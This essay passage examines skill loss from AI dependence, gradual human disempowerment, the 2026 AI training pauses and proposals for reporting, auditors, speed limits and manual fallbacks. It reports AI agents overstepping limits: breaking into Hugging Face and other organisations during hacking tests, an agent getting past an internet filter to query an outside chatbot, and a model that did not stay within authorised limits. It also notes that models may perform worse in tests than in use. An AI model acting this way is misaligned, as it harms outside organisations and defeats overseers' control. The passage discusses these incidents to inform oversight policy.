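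In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without help. The group with AI scored 50 percent on average and the other group 67 percent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

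Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain things generally scored 65 percent or more, while those who let it do the work scored below 40. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to use it in these ways, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were more motivated to learn. The experiment covered a single session with one library, so it can't show what a programmer will know after five years of working with AI.

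Skills that nobody learns are harder to recover than skills that have faded, because there are no former experts who only need practice. Suppose a country has 8,000 people who can run its power grid by hand, spread evenly across 40-year careers, and it stops training new ones. After 35 years, 1,000 are left. If each expert, old or new, can then train one more every four years, and nobody else retires, the country will have 8,000 again after three rounds of training, or 12 years. If it waits about four and a half years longer to start, only 125 experts remain, and rebuilding takes six rounds, or 24 years.

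Manuals and recordings would make relearning the skills faster, and AI itself might be the best teacher available. Its teaching would help a country that wanted spare capacity in case of a breakdown, but would help much less if people wanted the skills back because they had stopped trusting the AI.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover, even if no machine seeks power. They say economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people make deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because these institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass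 it on.

If machines supply the work, a government no longer needs its people's labor. Suppose it gets 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike threatens most of its income, so it has to listen to workers. If machines take over most jobs and wages bring in only 10 percent, the government can ignore a strike and has more reason to please whoever owns the machines.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that grow rich through automation can use their money to influence laws and the media. Laws that favour automation then make human workers even less important, and people who get their news and companionship from machines may not object. Each step can be legal and profitable for whoever takes it. In the end, people might be unable to recover their influence, because the usual means, such as strikes, boycotts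 and votes, would no longer have much effect.

Joy quoted an older version of this argument from Moravec, who expected robot industries in a completely free market to compete for materials, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output. Kulveit and colleagues doubt we can count on governments to do this, because a state that doesn't need its citizens has less reason to protect them.

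Ryan Greenblatt argued in an online comment on the paper that the process is implausible if each AI system reliably does what its users intend and such systems cost little more than others. People could then ask their own AI advisers what was happening to them, and owners and voters would have capable help in resisting it. This is a serious objection, but a warning isn't enough if people would lose a lot by acting on it, as in the two-company example, where both companies know exactly where they are heading.

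Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. They supply hardly any labour, yet democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them, because they vote. Political rights can therefore protect people whose work nobody needs. But workers also have reason to defend pensions, since they expect to retire one day. Nobody knows whether political rights would protect people equally well if almost nobody worked.

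States funded by oil offer a partial test, because they depend less on taxing their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. The safest conclusion is that institutions that are strong before such a change can survive it. That is a reason to settle who controls and benefits from the machines while governments still need workers.

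### The pauses of 2026

AI companies showed in 2026 that they can stop some of their work at short notice. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused the trial-and-error training that prepares models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

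OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that it also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

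These pauses delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, so they are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. But they were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down in a September essay, and ten days later the company released a new version of its Opus model, as Wang and Soni note. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*, Anthropic was trying to keep pace with OpenAI.

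The pauses also followed incidents that nobody could overlook, and the delegation scenario might never produce one. If a laboratory understands a little less of its own research every month, there is no obvious day to stop. In February, Anthropic had given up a firmer commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

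Stopping development is also much easier than withdrawing systems that people already use. When a company halts a training run, it delays its next product, but the models it has already sold keep working. A few executives can make that decision and reverse it a week later. If a hospital withdraws the system that plans its surgeries, patients wait from the first day, and somebody must plan them another way.

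OpenAI faced a mild version of this problem in August 2025, when it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on the day it introduced GPT-5. Users complained so strongly that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. Probably few of them depended on it for anything vital, and they had a newer model to use instead.

In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that the Department of War also declared Anthropic a security risk, that a district court largely sided with the company in August, and that an appeals court upheld the designation in September. So even a government that wants to drop one supplier can face months of litigation. Agencies can also switch to similar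 models from Anthropic's rivals, which would not return any work to people.

### Reporting, auditors and speed limits

Chan and colleagues propose that leading AI companies report how far they have automated their research, how fast AI is progressing and how they divide their research spending. The companies would also have to disclose whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. This last item is especially useful because a company can keep control of every important decision after delegating 90 percent of its tasks, or lose that control after delegating far fewer.

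The reports would have to be frequent. According to UA.News, Anthropic admits that it hasn't always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and may fail to do so in future. If the pace of progress doubled every three months, it would be 16 times as fast by the time an annual report was due. Frequent reports would also take little extra work, since companies already collect much of this information for their own use.

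Embedded auditors would work inside a company and check its reports against its records. METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic lasted longer than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and its successor. An outside team that starts over with each model could therefore finish after the next one is on sale, whereas auditors who stay can follow the work as it happens. They need access to evidence the company would rather keep secret, an income that doesn't depend on its goodwill, and somebody to act on what they find. An auditor who discovers that nobody understands the latest training method can't stop its use unless a regulator or the company's board has given her that power.

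A speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities would address competition more directly, because it would remove the advantage of going faster. But capabilities are hard to limit directly, because a company knows what a model can do only after training it, and may underestimate its abilities if it performs worse in tests than in use. A minimum interval between generations would be easier to enforce, but it would limit only the number of improvements, not their size. With three months between generations, performance grows 16-fold in a year if each generation doubles it, and 256-fold if each quadruples it. A regulator could also limit compute, though better algorithms would gradually weaken that limit.

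Chan and colleagues also recommend monitoring high-stakes experiments, preparing ways to shut them down, and doing AI research in secure environments, such as networks with no outside connection. In the September incident, OpenAI's agent got past a filter, but it could not have reached an outside chatbot from a computer with no link to the internet. Isolation would slow researchers' work, since they and their agents constantly look things up online.

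If only one country adopted such rules, its companies would be exposed to foreign rivals. The same proposals therefore include international agreements to slow down if necessary, and tools for verifying compliance that governments would develop in advance. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, which would reveal a large hidden facility. Software research would be harder to detect, because a data centre may look much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or testing new algorithms.

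### Keeping a way back

All these measures apply to the companies that develop AI, so they would do little to help a power company whose staff no longer know how to run its grid. Organisations that use AI need people who can still do the essential work themselves, and equipment that lets them do it.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that is too risky. If each operator in a control room spent five of 220 working days a year running a simulated grid by hand, the practice would take up only 2.3 percent of working time. Bainbridge also noted that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of. Beginners need more than occasional practice. The experiment by Shen and Tamkin suggests that they should do some of their early work without AI, or at least use it to explain things instead of having it do the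 work for them.

Fallbacks can't restore everything. The software company with 500,000 modules could maintain only a tenth of them by hand, however well it trained its engineers, but it could decide in advance which tenth it needs most. A water company might keep hand-operated valves and trained staff to supply drinking water, and let its billing stop.

The Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro had to return to older methods in March 2019, when hackers locked its computers. Joe Tidy reports in the BBC article *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* (2019) that the company's 35,000 employees turned to pen and paper and that some production lines switched to manual operation. At some sites, retired workers came back to show their former colleagues how to work the old way. The company kept working because its machinery still had manual controls and people who had used them were still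 around to help.

Competition discourages such precautions, because a company that pays to maintain backup skills and manual controls has higher costs than one that doesn't. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by requiring every company that provides an essential service to take the same precautions. It could also require a yearly drill in which staff run part of the service without AI for a day, and publish how many customers they served.
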